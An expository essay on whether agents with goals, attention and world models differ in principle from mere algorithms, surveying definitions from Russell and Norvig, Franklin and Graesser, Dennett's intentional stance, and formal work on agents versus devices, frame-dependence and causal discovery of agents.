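# Is there a principled difference between an algorithm that responds to inputs and an agent with goals, attention and a world model?

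## What is being asked when an agent is contrasted with an algorithm?

An algorithm is a finite set of exact instructions for turning an input into an output. An agent, in the broad sense used in artificial intelligence, is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. In ordinary talk, people often contrast the two, calling a calculator or a spam filter "just an algorithm" and reserving "agent" for a system that seems to have goals, attend to whatever bears on those goals, and have some picture of the world it acts in. The question is whether that contrast marks a real difference between systems and, if so, what that difference is.

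The contrast is muddled as stated, because every agent that runs on a computer is also an algorithm. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of a widely used textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) write that agent = architecture + program. The architecture is the computing device with its sensors and effectors (wheels, arms, a screen). The program is an ordinary algorithm that takes input from the sensors and returns an action. The equation has no separate term for agency. So either some algorithms differ from others in a way that justifies calling them agents, or the difference lies outside the algorithm, in how the device connects to its surroundings, where its goals came from, or what an observer gains by describing it as an agent.

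### The observation-action loop

Formal work usually starts from a loop with two halves. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, a post on the mathematics of agents, one half is the environment, which at any moment is in some state s. The other half is the system under study. It has an internal state m, which is whatever it retains from one step to the next, such as a memory. At each step the system receives an observation o, which may reveal only part of s. It updates its internal state and puts out an action a, and the environment changes in response:

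o = obs(s),  m′ = U(m, o),  a = act(m′),  s′ = E(s, a)

Here U is the rule that updates the internal state, and E is the rule that updates the environment. The cycle then repeats from s′ and m′. The post notes that the setting is symmetrical, since the equations keep their form when the two halves are swapped. The equations equally describe a room that takes the thermostat's switching as input and returns a temperature as output. Taking part in such a loop therefore cannot make one half an agent and the other half its surroundings.

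A system's policy is the rule by which it turns what it has observed so far into its next action, whatever happens inside it. The third edition of the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* calls this rule the "agent function" and distinguishes it from the program that computes it. Its example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which observes which square it is on and whether there is dirt there. If there is dirt it sucks, and otherwise it moves to the other square. There are four possible observations, so a table of this policy with a row for every possible history would need 4ᵀ rows for histories of length T. Three lines of code that look only at the present observation can implement the same policy. With this code, the cleaner is a reactive system, because stored rules determine its action from its present input and it predicts nothing.

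### Five kinds of agent program

The chapter then describes a series of designs from simplest to most complex, illustrating most of them with an automated taxi. The simplest is the simple reflex agent, a reactive system made of condition-action rules, such as braking when the brake lights of the car in front come on. These rules work only if the current observation contains everything relevant. Without its location sensor, the vacuum cleaner cannot determine which way to go from a clean square. If its rule is always to go left, it will be stuck forever when it starts in the left-hand square.

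The model-based reflex agent fixes this by keeping an internal state and using knowledge to update it. This knowledge covers how the world changes by itself (an overtaking car will be closer in a moment) and what the agent's own actions do (turning the wheel clockwise turns the car right). The second kind already amounts to a world model, meaning information in the system from which one can predict how its actions will affect its environment. But the agent uses it only to work out what the world is like now, and still chooses its actions by stored rules.

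The goal-based agent also has a description of desirable situations, such as being at the passenger's destination. It plans by predicting the outcomes of several possible actions and comparing them with that goal. The chapter calls this way of deciding "fundamentally different" from condition-action rules because it involves the future. In the chapter's example, when it starts to rain, a goal-based taxi needs one correction to its information about how well the brakes work, and every manoeuvre that depends on braking changes accordingly. For the reflex taxi, someone has to rewrite many rules.

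A goal only divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. A utility-based agent instead uses a function that assigns a number to each state of the world, so the taxi can trade speed against safety, or weigh a likely small success against an unlikely large one. Learning can be added to any of the four types of agent. A learning element changes the part that selects actions, a critic provides feedback by comparing results with a fixed outside standard, and a "problem generator" proposes experiments, such as trying the brakes on different road surfaces.

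The step to goals and planning matters most for the contrast with a mere algorithm, and psychologists drew a similar line long before the textbook did. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues credit Edward Tolman, an early researcher on goal-directed choice, with the proposal that goal-directed behaviour relies on an internal model of the environment and not only on the record of past actions and their rewards. The ladder treats the model and planning as separate steps, since a system can have a model without planning. *Agent Design Space*, a section of another textbook, replaces the single ladder with ten separate dimensions. These include how far ahead a system plans, from not at all to indefinitely, whether it learns, and whether it describes the world as a bare list of states or in terms of objects and relations. A system can score high on one dimension and low on another, so it is harder to say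 how much of an agent it is than it would be with a single ladder.

Russell and Norvig count all five designs as agents, and did not mean any of them to separate agents from everything else. A clock can also be counted, as a "degenerate" agent that observes nothing and always moves its hands in the proper fashion. They add that a system's goals need not be represented inside it; the goals may only describe the standard by which its designer judges it. They treat the idea of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems".

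### A payroll program and a thermostat

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, found that definition too permissive. They objected that if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, then every program is an agent and the word distinguishes nothing. They define an autonomous agent more narrowly, as a system that is part of an environment, which it senses and acts on over time in pursuit of its own agenda. Its actions must also affect what it senses later.

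Their test case is a payroll program. One could say that it senses the world through its input and acts on it through its output. It still fails to qualify as an agent, because its output does not normally affect its later input and because it runs once, then lies idle until someone calls it again. A spell checker that a writer runs on a finished document fails for the same reasons. Yet a spell checker that monitors the typing and corrects it as the writer works might well be an agent, and the two checkers could use the same dictionary and the same routine for comparing words with it. The task therefore does not determine whether a program is an agent.

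A thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent. It sits in a room, senses the temperature and switches a heater, which changes the temperature it senses next, and this continues as long as it has power. Its agenda comes from its designer, but Franklin and Graesser allow for designed-in goals. They accept the result ("Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes") and note that a bacterium also qualifies.

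Arguing against a rival definition from IBM, Franklin and Graesser asked what would happen if the payroll program called itself on a certain day of each month. Under their own definition, this program would meet the requirement of running over time but would still lack feedback, because its output would not normally affect its later input. But if employees who see a small overtime payment log fewer hours the next month, the output does affect later input. Whether that counts depends on what "normally" covers and how widely one draws the environment. Franklin and Graesser partly concede this when they say that a system is an agent only relative to an environment; for example, a robot that has only cameras is not an agent in the dark. *Lifeworld Analysis*, an article on the environments of computational agents, makes a related point: the environment determines the effects of an agent's actions,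 so nobody can tell whether a pattern of behaviour is adaptive without knowing the environment. On this approach, agency is a relation between a program and its environment, so the same code can be an agent in one environment but not in another.

### Three senses of "principled"

Someone who asks for a principled difference may want a sharp boundary that puts every system on one side or the other, a difference that doesn't depend on the observer's interests, or only a distinction that helps explain what systems do or predict what they will do next. A distinction can meet some of these standards without meeting all of them. The legal age of majority is a sharp boundary, but a legislature chose it. Hot water shades into cold with no sharp boundary, but the water's temperature doesn't depend on who measures it, and it can be used to predict whether an egg will cook.

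Hardly anyone in this literature defends a sharp boundary. Franklin and Graesser say that only mathematical concepts have sharp edges and that their own definition "must fail around the edges". Whether agency exists independently of the observer is much more contested. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) considers a slime mould, a single-celled organism without a nervous system. The mould finds the shortest path through a maze to food and, when researchers cut that path, finds the second-best. A control theorist sees a feedback system with minimal agency. A developmental biologist sees clear goal-directed behaviour, and a cognitive scientist might deny agency altogether because the mould has no memory system and no explicit representation of a goal. Hallgren concludes that attributing agency is a modelling choice made for its predictive power, not the discovery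 of an inherent property. This builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as rational and as having beliefs and desires.

The slime mould example shows only that disciplines use different criteria for the word "agent", not that the criteria themselves depend on the observer. Whether the mould stores a representation of its goal is a question about the mould, and the cognitive scientist denies that it is an agent because they think it stores none. We could drop the word "agent" and still ask which systems have which of these features.

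In the least demanding sense, a system is an agent if it is useful to describe it as one, and some systems don't meet even this standard. One can describe a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 when given "2 + 2 =", but *Intelligent Agents* observes that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator.

### Behaviour and structure

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing what a system does with how it does it. Agent-like behaviour means steering the environment toward particular outcomes across many circumstances. Agent-like structure means having an internal world model, a representation of goals, and a process that uses both to choose actions. *Behavior versus structure* illustrates the difference with x + x and 2x, which always give the same result, though one adds and the other multiplies. Quicksort and bubble sort both put a list in order, but by quite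 different steps. Infinitely many algorithms compute any given computable function, and they vary in length and running time.

The slime mould behaves like an agent, at least in mazes, and the dispute is over whether it has the structure of one. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* gives a simpler case. In a maze without loops, the rule "stay against the left wall" always leads to the exit, so a wall-follower gets out just as reliably as a system that draws a map and plans on it. The post proposes testing policies in a more varied class of environments, where simple tricks of this kind should stop working. The hope behind this is stated in *Agent structure problem*, a page by Dovetail, the research group that wrote the post. It conjectures that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure, though nobody has yet made the conjecture precise. The obvious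 worry is that a lookup table, which lists the action to take for each possible history of observations, could behave like an agent without having that structure.

### A cart with three controllers

An imaginary cart illustrates the distinctions. It carries parcels across a floor five squares wide and three deep. In the middle column, the top square is a wall, the middle square is a door and the bottom square is an open gap, so the cart can stand on fourteen squares. It loads at the left end of the middle row and delivers to a depot at the right end. Its sensors report its position and which neighbouring squares are open. Three different controllers could drive it.

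Controller A is a stored table with fourteen entries, each matching a position to a move. It sends the cart from the top and bottom rows to the middle row, then east along that row, and stops it at the depot. Controller B has fixed rules and a memory of where the cart has been on the current trip. It moves to an unvisited open square, trying east, north, south and west in that order. If there is none, it goes back to the square from which it first entered the current one. It stops at the depot. Controller C has a map, a destination and a search routine that finds the shortest route between two squares on the map.

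On an ordinary day, all three drive the cart four squares east, through the door, and an observer could not tell them apart. All three also satisfy Franklin and Graesser's definition, as the thermostat does, because each move changes the position that the cart senses next. The definition therefore distinguishes the cart from the payroll program but does not distinguish A from C.

Now someone shuts the door. On another day, the door is open again, but the depot has moved to the top left corner, one square from the loading point.

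| Controller | The door shuts | The depot moves |
|---|---|---|
| A: stored table | The cart pushes at the door indefinitely. Four of the fourteen rows need rewriting. | The cart goes to the old depot. Seven rows need rewriting. |
| B: rules and memory | The cart arrives in ten moves. Nothing needs rewriting. | The stopping rule needs rewriting. The cart then takes 23 moves, unless someone also changes the order of directions. |
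| C: map and search | One entry on the map changes. The cart arrives in six moves. | The destination entry changes. The cart arrives in one move. |

The row counts are for a table that gives a shortest route from every square. *Intelligent Agents* claims that a reflex agent's rules "must all be replaced" when the destination changes. On this small floor, half of them can stay because they only bring the cart to the middle row, but someone still has to check all fourteen. A's table is right on an ordinary day because its author knew the floor plan. Russell and Norvig say such designs have no autonomy, since the calculation of the best actions is built in from the start. They compare them to a dung beetle that loses its ball of dung on the way to its nest but still goes through the motions of plugging the entrance. Letting the table read the whole observation, including the shut door, wouldn't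 help unless its author had foreseen that case. A finite table needs a default action for everything it doesn't list, and *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* turns a table into a policy by adding one.

B gets round the shut door with no map and no prediction of where a move will lead, so a detour is weak evidence of planning. *A phylogeny of agents* describes the same behaviour in an ant colony, which finds another route when something blocks its path, although each ant follows simple rules about scent trails and obstacles. B's lack of planning shows after the second change, when it searches nearly the whole floor for a square next to its starting point.

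C can fail too. If nothing updates its map when the door shuts, the search returns the old route and the cart keeps pushing at the door, exactly as it does under A. *Behavior versus structure* therefore goes too far in holding that agent-like structure implies agent-like behaviour in general, beyond the inputs that anyone has tested. C's structure does allow one correction to the map to repair every route at once, but making that correction depends on the sensors or an engineer.

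## Is agency only a useful way of describing a system?

Hallgren's conclusion that attributing agency is a modelling choice leaves open how free that choice is. If any description that suits an observer will do, a stone can be as much of an agent as a chess player. Dennett (1981), who invented the intentional stance, rejected this view in *True Believers*, holding that observers can choose whether to adopt the stance but not whether it works.

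Dennett drew on two opposed views of belief. On the first, whether someone has a belief is an internal matter that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks about it, like whether they have a virus. On the second, it depends partly on the interests of whoever is judging, like whether someone has talent or style. Dennett argued that belief is an objective phenomenon, but that we can discern it only by adopting a particular predictive strategy, and confirm it only by seeing how well that strategy works.

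### Three ways to predict a system

In the physical stance, an observer predicts what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, the observer assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended. Anyone can tell from the dial when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it, although the prediction fails if someone fills the clock with liquid helium. In the intentional stance, the observer works out what a thing ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. In chess, this seldom identifies a single move, but Dennett estimates that it narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

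The strategy seems to work even on objects for which it yields no new predictions. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose it believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and so does the lectern. Dennett answers that we already knew the lectern would do nothing, and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and some computers, the strategy gives us predictions that we could get in no other practical way.

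One objection to that answer is that it makes agency depend on our ignorance. An engineer can understand a thermostat without assuming it has beliefs, and a clever enough physicist could do the same with us. Dennett responds to a version of this objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians able to predict every human movement from particle physics. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements, even by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see this, Dennett says, they have missed something "perfectly objective", a regularity that exists whether or not they need it to make their predictions.

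I think the reply gives Dennett half of what he needs. He compares the broker's order to a spark plug, since many different devices could fit the same socket and do the same job. So the fact that many physical events could play the same part doesn't distinguish agents from engine parts. Agents must differ because assuming they are rational helps to predict them, and this comes in degrees.

Dennett finds "no magic moment" between a thermostat and a person. One might grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, for example that the room is too cold. But the same mechanism, wired to other devices, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing inside it is specifically about heat. If an engineer adds a camera that can recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer, each addition reduces the number of other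 jobs the system could do without being reorganised. People are at the far end of this scale, because their internal organisation fits almost no surroundings but their own. The number of different surroundings an organisation would fit is a fact about the system and doesn't depend on the observer.

### When is a pattern real?

Ten years later, Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gave a more exact account of what the Martians miss. He printed six rectangles, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program had filled them with alternating blocks of ten black and ten white dots, which made five black bars, and had then added different amounts of random noise. Sending one of these pictures dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only a few dots are wrong, sending the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions takes far fewer. As the noise increases, the list grows until the rule saves nothing. Dennett's criterion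 is that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than the dot-by-dot version, "whether or not anyone can concoct it", so which patterns exist does not depend on which ones an observer notices.

Dennett applies this to agents using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off together in steps. A cell with exactly three neighbours switched on will be on at the next step, one with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell will be off. Some arrangements of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, so one of them could play chess. An observer could predict its behaviour perfectly by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. The observer could also take a moment to work out White's best move and expect that move to be played. This shortcut sometimes fails, because the program may play badly or stray cells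 may drift in and break the machine. Dennett thinks we avoid just as much calculation when we predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at them.

None of this requires the system to contain anything resembling a belief. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains matching structures, something like sentences in an inner language. Dennett separates two empirical claims. The first, which he considers beyond serious doubt, is that people's behaviour fits the pattern of belief and desire. The second, that a similar pattern in the brain produces this behaviour, is a further hypothesis. He finds some support for it because it is hard to see how else a finite brain could cope with so many situations, but he doesn't think it has to be true. In the terms used for the slime mould, his test for agency is agent-like behaviour, and whether agent-like structure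 produces that behaviour remains to be discovered.

Dennett's criterion also allows more than one pattern in the same data. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who use different accounts of Ella's beliefs and desires to predict what she will do. Each is right most of the time and treats the misses as noise. They may disagree about momentous decisions, and there may be no regularity in who turns out to be right. Dennett holds that in that case no deeper fact settles which account gives her real beliefs. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how much realism this leaves, and proposes a stricter criterion, on which a physical system instantiates a pattern well only if a short program can compute the interpretation. If the interpretation needed a long list of special cases, that would count against the pattern.

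### Agents and devices

Dennett compared the stances informally. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned the comparison into a calculation that uses only a record of a system's inputs and outputs. They treat a system as a device when they directly describe how its outputs depend on its inputs, and as an agent when they describe what it optimises. Any system can be described both ways, so they ask which description makes the observed behaviour more probable.

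The calculation starts with a large collection of input-output functions. Each function d gets a weight w_d, and the weights add up to 1. If x stands for the inputs so far and y for the outputs, the probability of the outputs on the assumption that the system is a device is a weighted average, or mixture:

M_d(y | x) = Σ_d w_d · d(y | x)

The agent side has a collection of goals instead. For each goal u, the observer uses a model of the environment to work out the best action in every situation. The policy π_u takes a best action most of the time and some other action with probability ε. Because nobody knows how error-prone the system is, the calculation averages over all values of ε. It then averages over goals:

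M_g(y | x) = Σ_u w_u · π_u(y | x)

Finally, the observer gives "agent" and "device" a prior probability of one half each and applies Bayes' rule. The halves cancel:

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x))

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a simulated grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. A triangle moves up, down, left or right along a path the experimenter chooses. Described as a device, the triangle reacts only to what is in front of it (six kinds of cell) and to its own last move, which makes 24 possible situations. Assigning one of four moves to each situation gives 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible functions. Described as an agent, the triangle has one of only four possible goals, each of which is to reach a particular balloon.

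The results are negative log likelihoods (minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture gives to the path), so lower is better. Raising e (about 2.718) to the difference between two results converts that difference to odds. For the path straight to the magenta balloon, the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, which gives odds of about 940 to 1.

| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
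| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Over 200 million to 1 for "device" |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | About 940 to 1 for "agent" |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | About 98,000 to 1 for "agent" |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | About 12 to 1 for "device" |

The test doesn't require perfect rationality. The roundabout trip to the blue balloon gets higher odds of agency than the direct trip to the magenta one. The blue balloon is hard to reach, so getting there over 66 steps is strong evidence of agency even if many of the steps are wasted.

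Each move in the random walk is one of four, so listing 100 moves one by one takes 200 bits. Dividing the negative log likelihoods by 0.693 converts them to bits, which gives 204 for the device description and 208 for the agent description. Both are longer than the plain list, so by Dennett's criterion neither captures a pattern. (For the circling path, the device description takes 26 bits and the plain list takes 50.) Bayes' rule still assigns "device" a probability of 92%, because it divides all the probability between these two descriptions. The 92% therefore means only that the device description is slightly less bad than the agent description.

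The calculation by Orseau and colleagues also classifies a system that follows the walls as a device. They note that any temptation to say it wants to avoid walls fades once one has the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". They may be right, but their calculation didn't test this, because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals. It compared the reactive rule only with the idea that the system was trying to reach a balloon.

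The result depends heavily on which goals an agent is allowed to have. On one path, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. If agents must keep a single goal throughout, the agent description scores 92.14 and the device description 64.49, where lower is better. That gives odds of about a trillion to one for "device". Orseau and colleagues then allow an agent to change goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. The agent description now scores 30.30, which gives odds of about 700 trillion to one for "agent". The path is the same in both calculations, so the reversal comes entirely from the assumption about what agents can do. The new assumption is reasonable, since people do change their minds. It also makes changes of goal rare, so not every erratic path counts as a series of new goals.

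### What the calculation leaves to the observer

The device descriptions in the grid world were deliberately simple. One could instead allow every computable function as a device and give each a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its description length, the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed language. Some program of c bits can then take any goal and compute the best actions for it. Combining this program with the description of a goal gives a device that behaves exactly like the agent. An agent that takes ℓ bits to describe is therefore also a device that takes ℓ + c bits, so the odds in favour of "agent" can never rise above about 2^c, however long we observe the system.

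To weaken this effect, Orseau and colleagues consider penalizing device descriptions for computing time as well as length. But agent descriptions get no penalty for the time needed to calculate the best actions, so nearly everything may then start to look like an agent. They suggest offsetting this by penalizing goals more heavily, for example by counting each bit of a goal's description twice. That figure does not follow from the theory. They acknowledge that the result depends on such choices and call it a subjective probability, which takes into account the observer's biases and background knowledge.

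Orseau and colleagues use AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as one informal example. Its policy network, which proposes moves, plays at a high level even without searching through possible continuations. Used this way, the network is purely reactive. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" takes one line. They conclude that a system can strongly invite the intentional stance even if it is entirely reactive. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

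The Go description is short only if it leaves out the work of deriving moves from the goal. Someone who knows that the network's goal is to win but can't play Go will predict very little. Whether or not we count the work of deriving moves, the calculation uses only behaviour, so on an ordinary day the parcel cart's three controllers all get the same probability of being an agent.

### Beliefs and goals for any system

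A fuller record might help. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) assumes that the observer knows how a system would respond, perhaps randomly, to every possible sequence of inputs. It represents this knowledge as a "transducer", which gives the probabilities of the next output and, after an output and an input have occurred, becomes another transducer that covers the rest of the future. The transducer contains nothing about the system's internal state, so it amounts to a policy.

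The observer then pairs the policy with an imagined environment, called a teleo-environment, which has a success signal that the system can't see. If the policy maximizes the chance that success occurs at least once, the observer may treat the system as believing it is in this environment and wanting this success. The environment need not resemble the system's real surroundings, because it represents only what the observer takes the system to believe.

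Any system passes this test at least trivially, because one can imagine an environment where success is impossible and all policies do equally well. A stricter test requires the policy to be the only best one. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), proves that the policies that pass this stricter test are exactly the deterministic ones, those that involve no chance. A policy that involves chance can't be the only best one, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies, and if the mixture is best, each policy in it is just as good. Conversely, any deterministic policy is the only best one in an imagined world where a single departure from it makes success impossible. The cart that pushes at a shut door forever can therefore be interpreted as a perfectly rational agent that believes any other move would make success impossible.

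The theorem gives a formal version of the problem that Dennett raised with his lectern. McGregor and colleagues call it a no-go theorem "in a sense" and present it as a challenge for Orseau and colleagues, since optimal behaviour has no special feature that an observer could look for. I don't think it refutes *Agents and Devices*. Orseau and colleagues give each goal a weight, so a system doesn't count as an agent merely because some goal fits it. If the weights favour short descriptions, a goal that spells out every required move will have a tiny weight. But the theorem does show that without prior assumptions about which goals are plausible, even complete knowledge of a system's behaviour can't separate agents from anything else.

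Their framework does constrain how an observer's attributions can change over time, but here too the observer has a choice. Suppose a system's first step leads either to success and room X, or to failure and room Y, and its sensors can't tell the rooms apart. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. The system ends up in X nine times out of ten. If it wants to succeed at least once, it should still choose B, because it has already succeeded if it is in X, so its choice matters only in Y. An observer who sees it choose B can fit the behaviour perfectly either by saying that the system is now certain it is in Y, or by saying that it thinks it is probably in X but doesn't need another success.

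McGregor and colleagues show that if the system has unlimited memory and computation, an observer can always update in the way that leads to certainty about Y. The observer revises the attributed beliefs by Bayes' rule, using what the system has sensed and done and the added assumption that the system has not yet succeeded. They call this "value-laden filtering" because the goal affects how the beliefs change. Ordinary Bayesian updating also works if the observer rewrites the goal so that only the first success counts, and the evidence doesn't favour either account.

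Limits on memory can rule some attributions out. In a well-known puzzle, an absent-minded driver wants the second exit from a motorway but can't tell the exits apart or remember passing one. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never turns off, he misses both. His only best policy is to turn off at each exit with probability one half, which succeeds a quarter of the time. No attribution that updates by value-laden filtering fits this random policy. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such limits may help to explain why some attributions are better than others. Their framework can't yet rank attributions, which they describe as a crucial missing component, since Dennett's idea was that the intentional stance is far more useful for some systems than for others. They attribute beliefs to a system only in the sense that it behaves consistently with them, and don't claim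 that it reasons with them.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look inside the system instead. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which a decision-maker tries to collect rewards while seeing only part of the state of the world. They interpret a machine by assigning each of its internal states a probabilistic belief about the hidden part. When an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the new belief must follow from the old belief and the input by Bayes' rule. The machine's outputs must also be the best actions given its beliefs and goal. The beliefs may be false, but they must be consistent, so the observer can't assign them to states at will. Even so, McGregor and colleagues describe as relatively weak the conditions for an earlier version, which covers beliefs without goals, and note that such interpretations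 are not unique. Biehl and Virgo accordingly define an agent as a machine together with an interpretation of it.

### Four choices behind a verdict

The observer has choices about more than goals. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) use Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that deciding whether a system meets each of these conditions first requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

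Someone has to choose where to draw a system's boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which one can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. A learning program that processes its observations with a neural network presents the same choice. One can draw the boundary around the whole network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers, which makes the earlier layers part of the environment. This choice can change important properties of the system, including which policy is best.

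A bird seems to be the source of its own flapping, while a wall hit by a wrecking ball falls because of energy from the ball and its operator. Defining exactly when a system is the source of its actions requires a causal model. Abel and colleagues point to work by Kenton and colleagues in which the same situation contains an agent under one choice of causal variables and none under another.

Any system can meet the condition on goals if empty goals count, and McGregor and colleagues proved that the same problem arises in their own setting. Abel and colleagues give the examples of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, which can be described as its goal, and a rock with the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards a system is pursuing from its behaviour, has a matching result. If the reward is always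 zero, every behaviour is optimal, so no behaviour can rule that reward out. Excluding empty goals requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or Dennett's test of usefulness.

Whether a system is adaptive depends on what counts as a change. A fixed policy, which assigns an action to each input, is adaptive if its output only has to vary with the input. It is not adaptive if experience has to change the policy itself, because it always responds to the same input in the same way.

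Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave an exact definition of frames and a formal proof to later work. They also say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

### Relative in the way that velocity is?

A property can depend on a frame of reference without being subjective. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track. Once someone names the frame, anyone can check the figure, and adding the train's speed converts the first figure into the second.

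Some verdicts about agency are relative in this way. Everyone who uses these mixtures and equal priors gets odds of 940 to 1 in favor of an agent for the path to the magenta balloon. Someone who initially thinks devices are 100 times more common than agents gets about 9 to 1 from the same path, and either observer can convert the other's result by multiplying or dividing by 100. Verdicts can also be relative to where we draw a system's boundary. A person and a person with a stick are different systems, so different verdicts about them don't conflict.

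Adaptivity is a simpler case. It seems relative because the same word is used for two properties. A system is adaptive by one standard if its output varies with its input, and by the other if its rule changes with experience. The cart's stored table meets the first standard but not the second, and every observer can agree on both results.

The comparison with velocity fails when it comes to choosing between frames. Physicists treat uniformly moving frames as equals because the laws of motion take the same form in all of them. Abel and colleagues call the choices behind agency arbitrary, but they offer no comparable argument that all frames are equally good. Their examples show only that one has to choose. Some frames also predict worse than others. On the path where the triangle changes goals, the fixed-goal description would have predicted its moves much less accurately than the description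 that allows changes. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's idea could become a principle for selecting frames by their power to predict or explain. Such a principle would rule out treating the lectern as an agent, though it might still leave some frames tied, as with Brown and Jones.

Goals leave the most room for choice. A frame, as Abel and colleagues define it, includes the standard for what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, so one could pick the standard that gives the answer one wants. If that makes agency relative, nearly everything is relative. Whether a man is tall depends on what counts as tall, but his height in centimetres doesn't. Agency would need a similar underlying quantity. The difference between the two log likelihoods is a candidate, and it is objective in the sense that anyone can recompute it. But it also depends on the list of goals, the range of devices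 and the weight given to computing time, and nobody has yet found a non-arbitrary way to set these.

So the intentional stance does not make agency a matter of taste, but it doesn't supply a scale independent of the observer's assumptions. This is partly because these methods work from a policy that the observer takes as given. Once the causal variables are chosen, however, an experimenter can go beyond watching or reinterpreting a system by changing what its actions bring about and seeing whether it comes to act differently.

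## Would the system act differently if its actions had different effects?

A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stays the same size if someone widens the pipe. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this contrast to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

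The rock also illustrates their complaint about the calculation by Orseau and colleagues, which compares descriptions of what a system actually does. Such a comparison can make a lucky fit look like a purpose. It also reveals little when a system makes a single choice between two options, since no description can be much shorter than the choice itself. An experimenter can still change the effects of that choice and see whether the choice changes.

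### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse that stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1.

Three object-level variables describe what happens in one trial: the mouse's choice D, its final position X, and U, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Each has a mechanism variable, which describes how the object-level variable comes about. The mechanism of D is the mouse's policy, the mechanism of X is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism of U is how likely the cheese is to be on each side.

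An intervention sets a variable by overriding whatever normally determines it. Lifting the mouse into the left-hand square on one trial is an intervention on X. Changing the ice on every trial, for long enough that the mouse can learn about it, is an intervention on the mechanism of X. The test requires the second kind, because a mouse can only adapt to a change it can discover.

At the start, choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will learn to choose left. They also swap if the experimenter leaves the ice alone and puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten.

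### Finding the decision and the goal

The discovery procedure starts without labels for which variables are decisions or goals. It holds all but two variables fixed, changes one of the two, and checks whether the other responds. Repeating this for every pair gives a diagram of which variables depend on which. The mouse's policy depends on both the ice and where the cheese is placed.

The next step is to find out which of these the mouse cares about for its own sake. The experimenter first makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, for example by handing it out at random. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Nothing in the model depends on U, so the experimenter has no similar link to cut after it, and the policy still depends on where the cheese is placed.

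A second test checks that the policy responds because of the choice's effects. The experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. If the policy still changed when the cheese moved, something other than the choice's effects would have to be the cause. The policy no longer changes, so the dependence passes. Kenton and colleagues call a dependence that passes both tests "terminal". The variable whose mechanism responds is a decision (D), and the variable whose mechanism it responds to is a goal (U).

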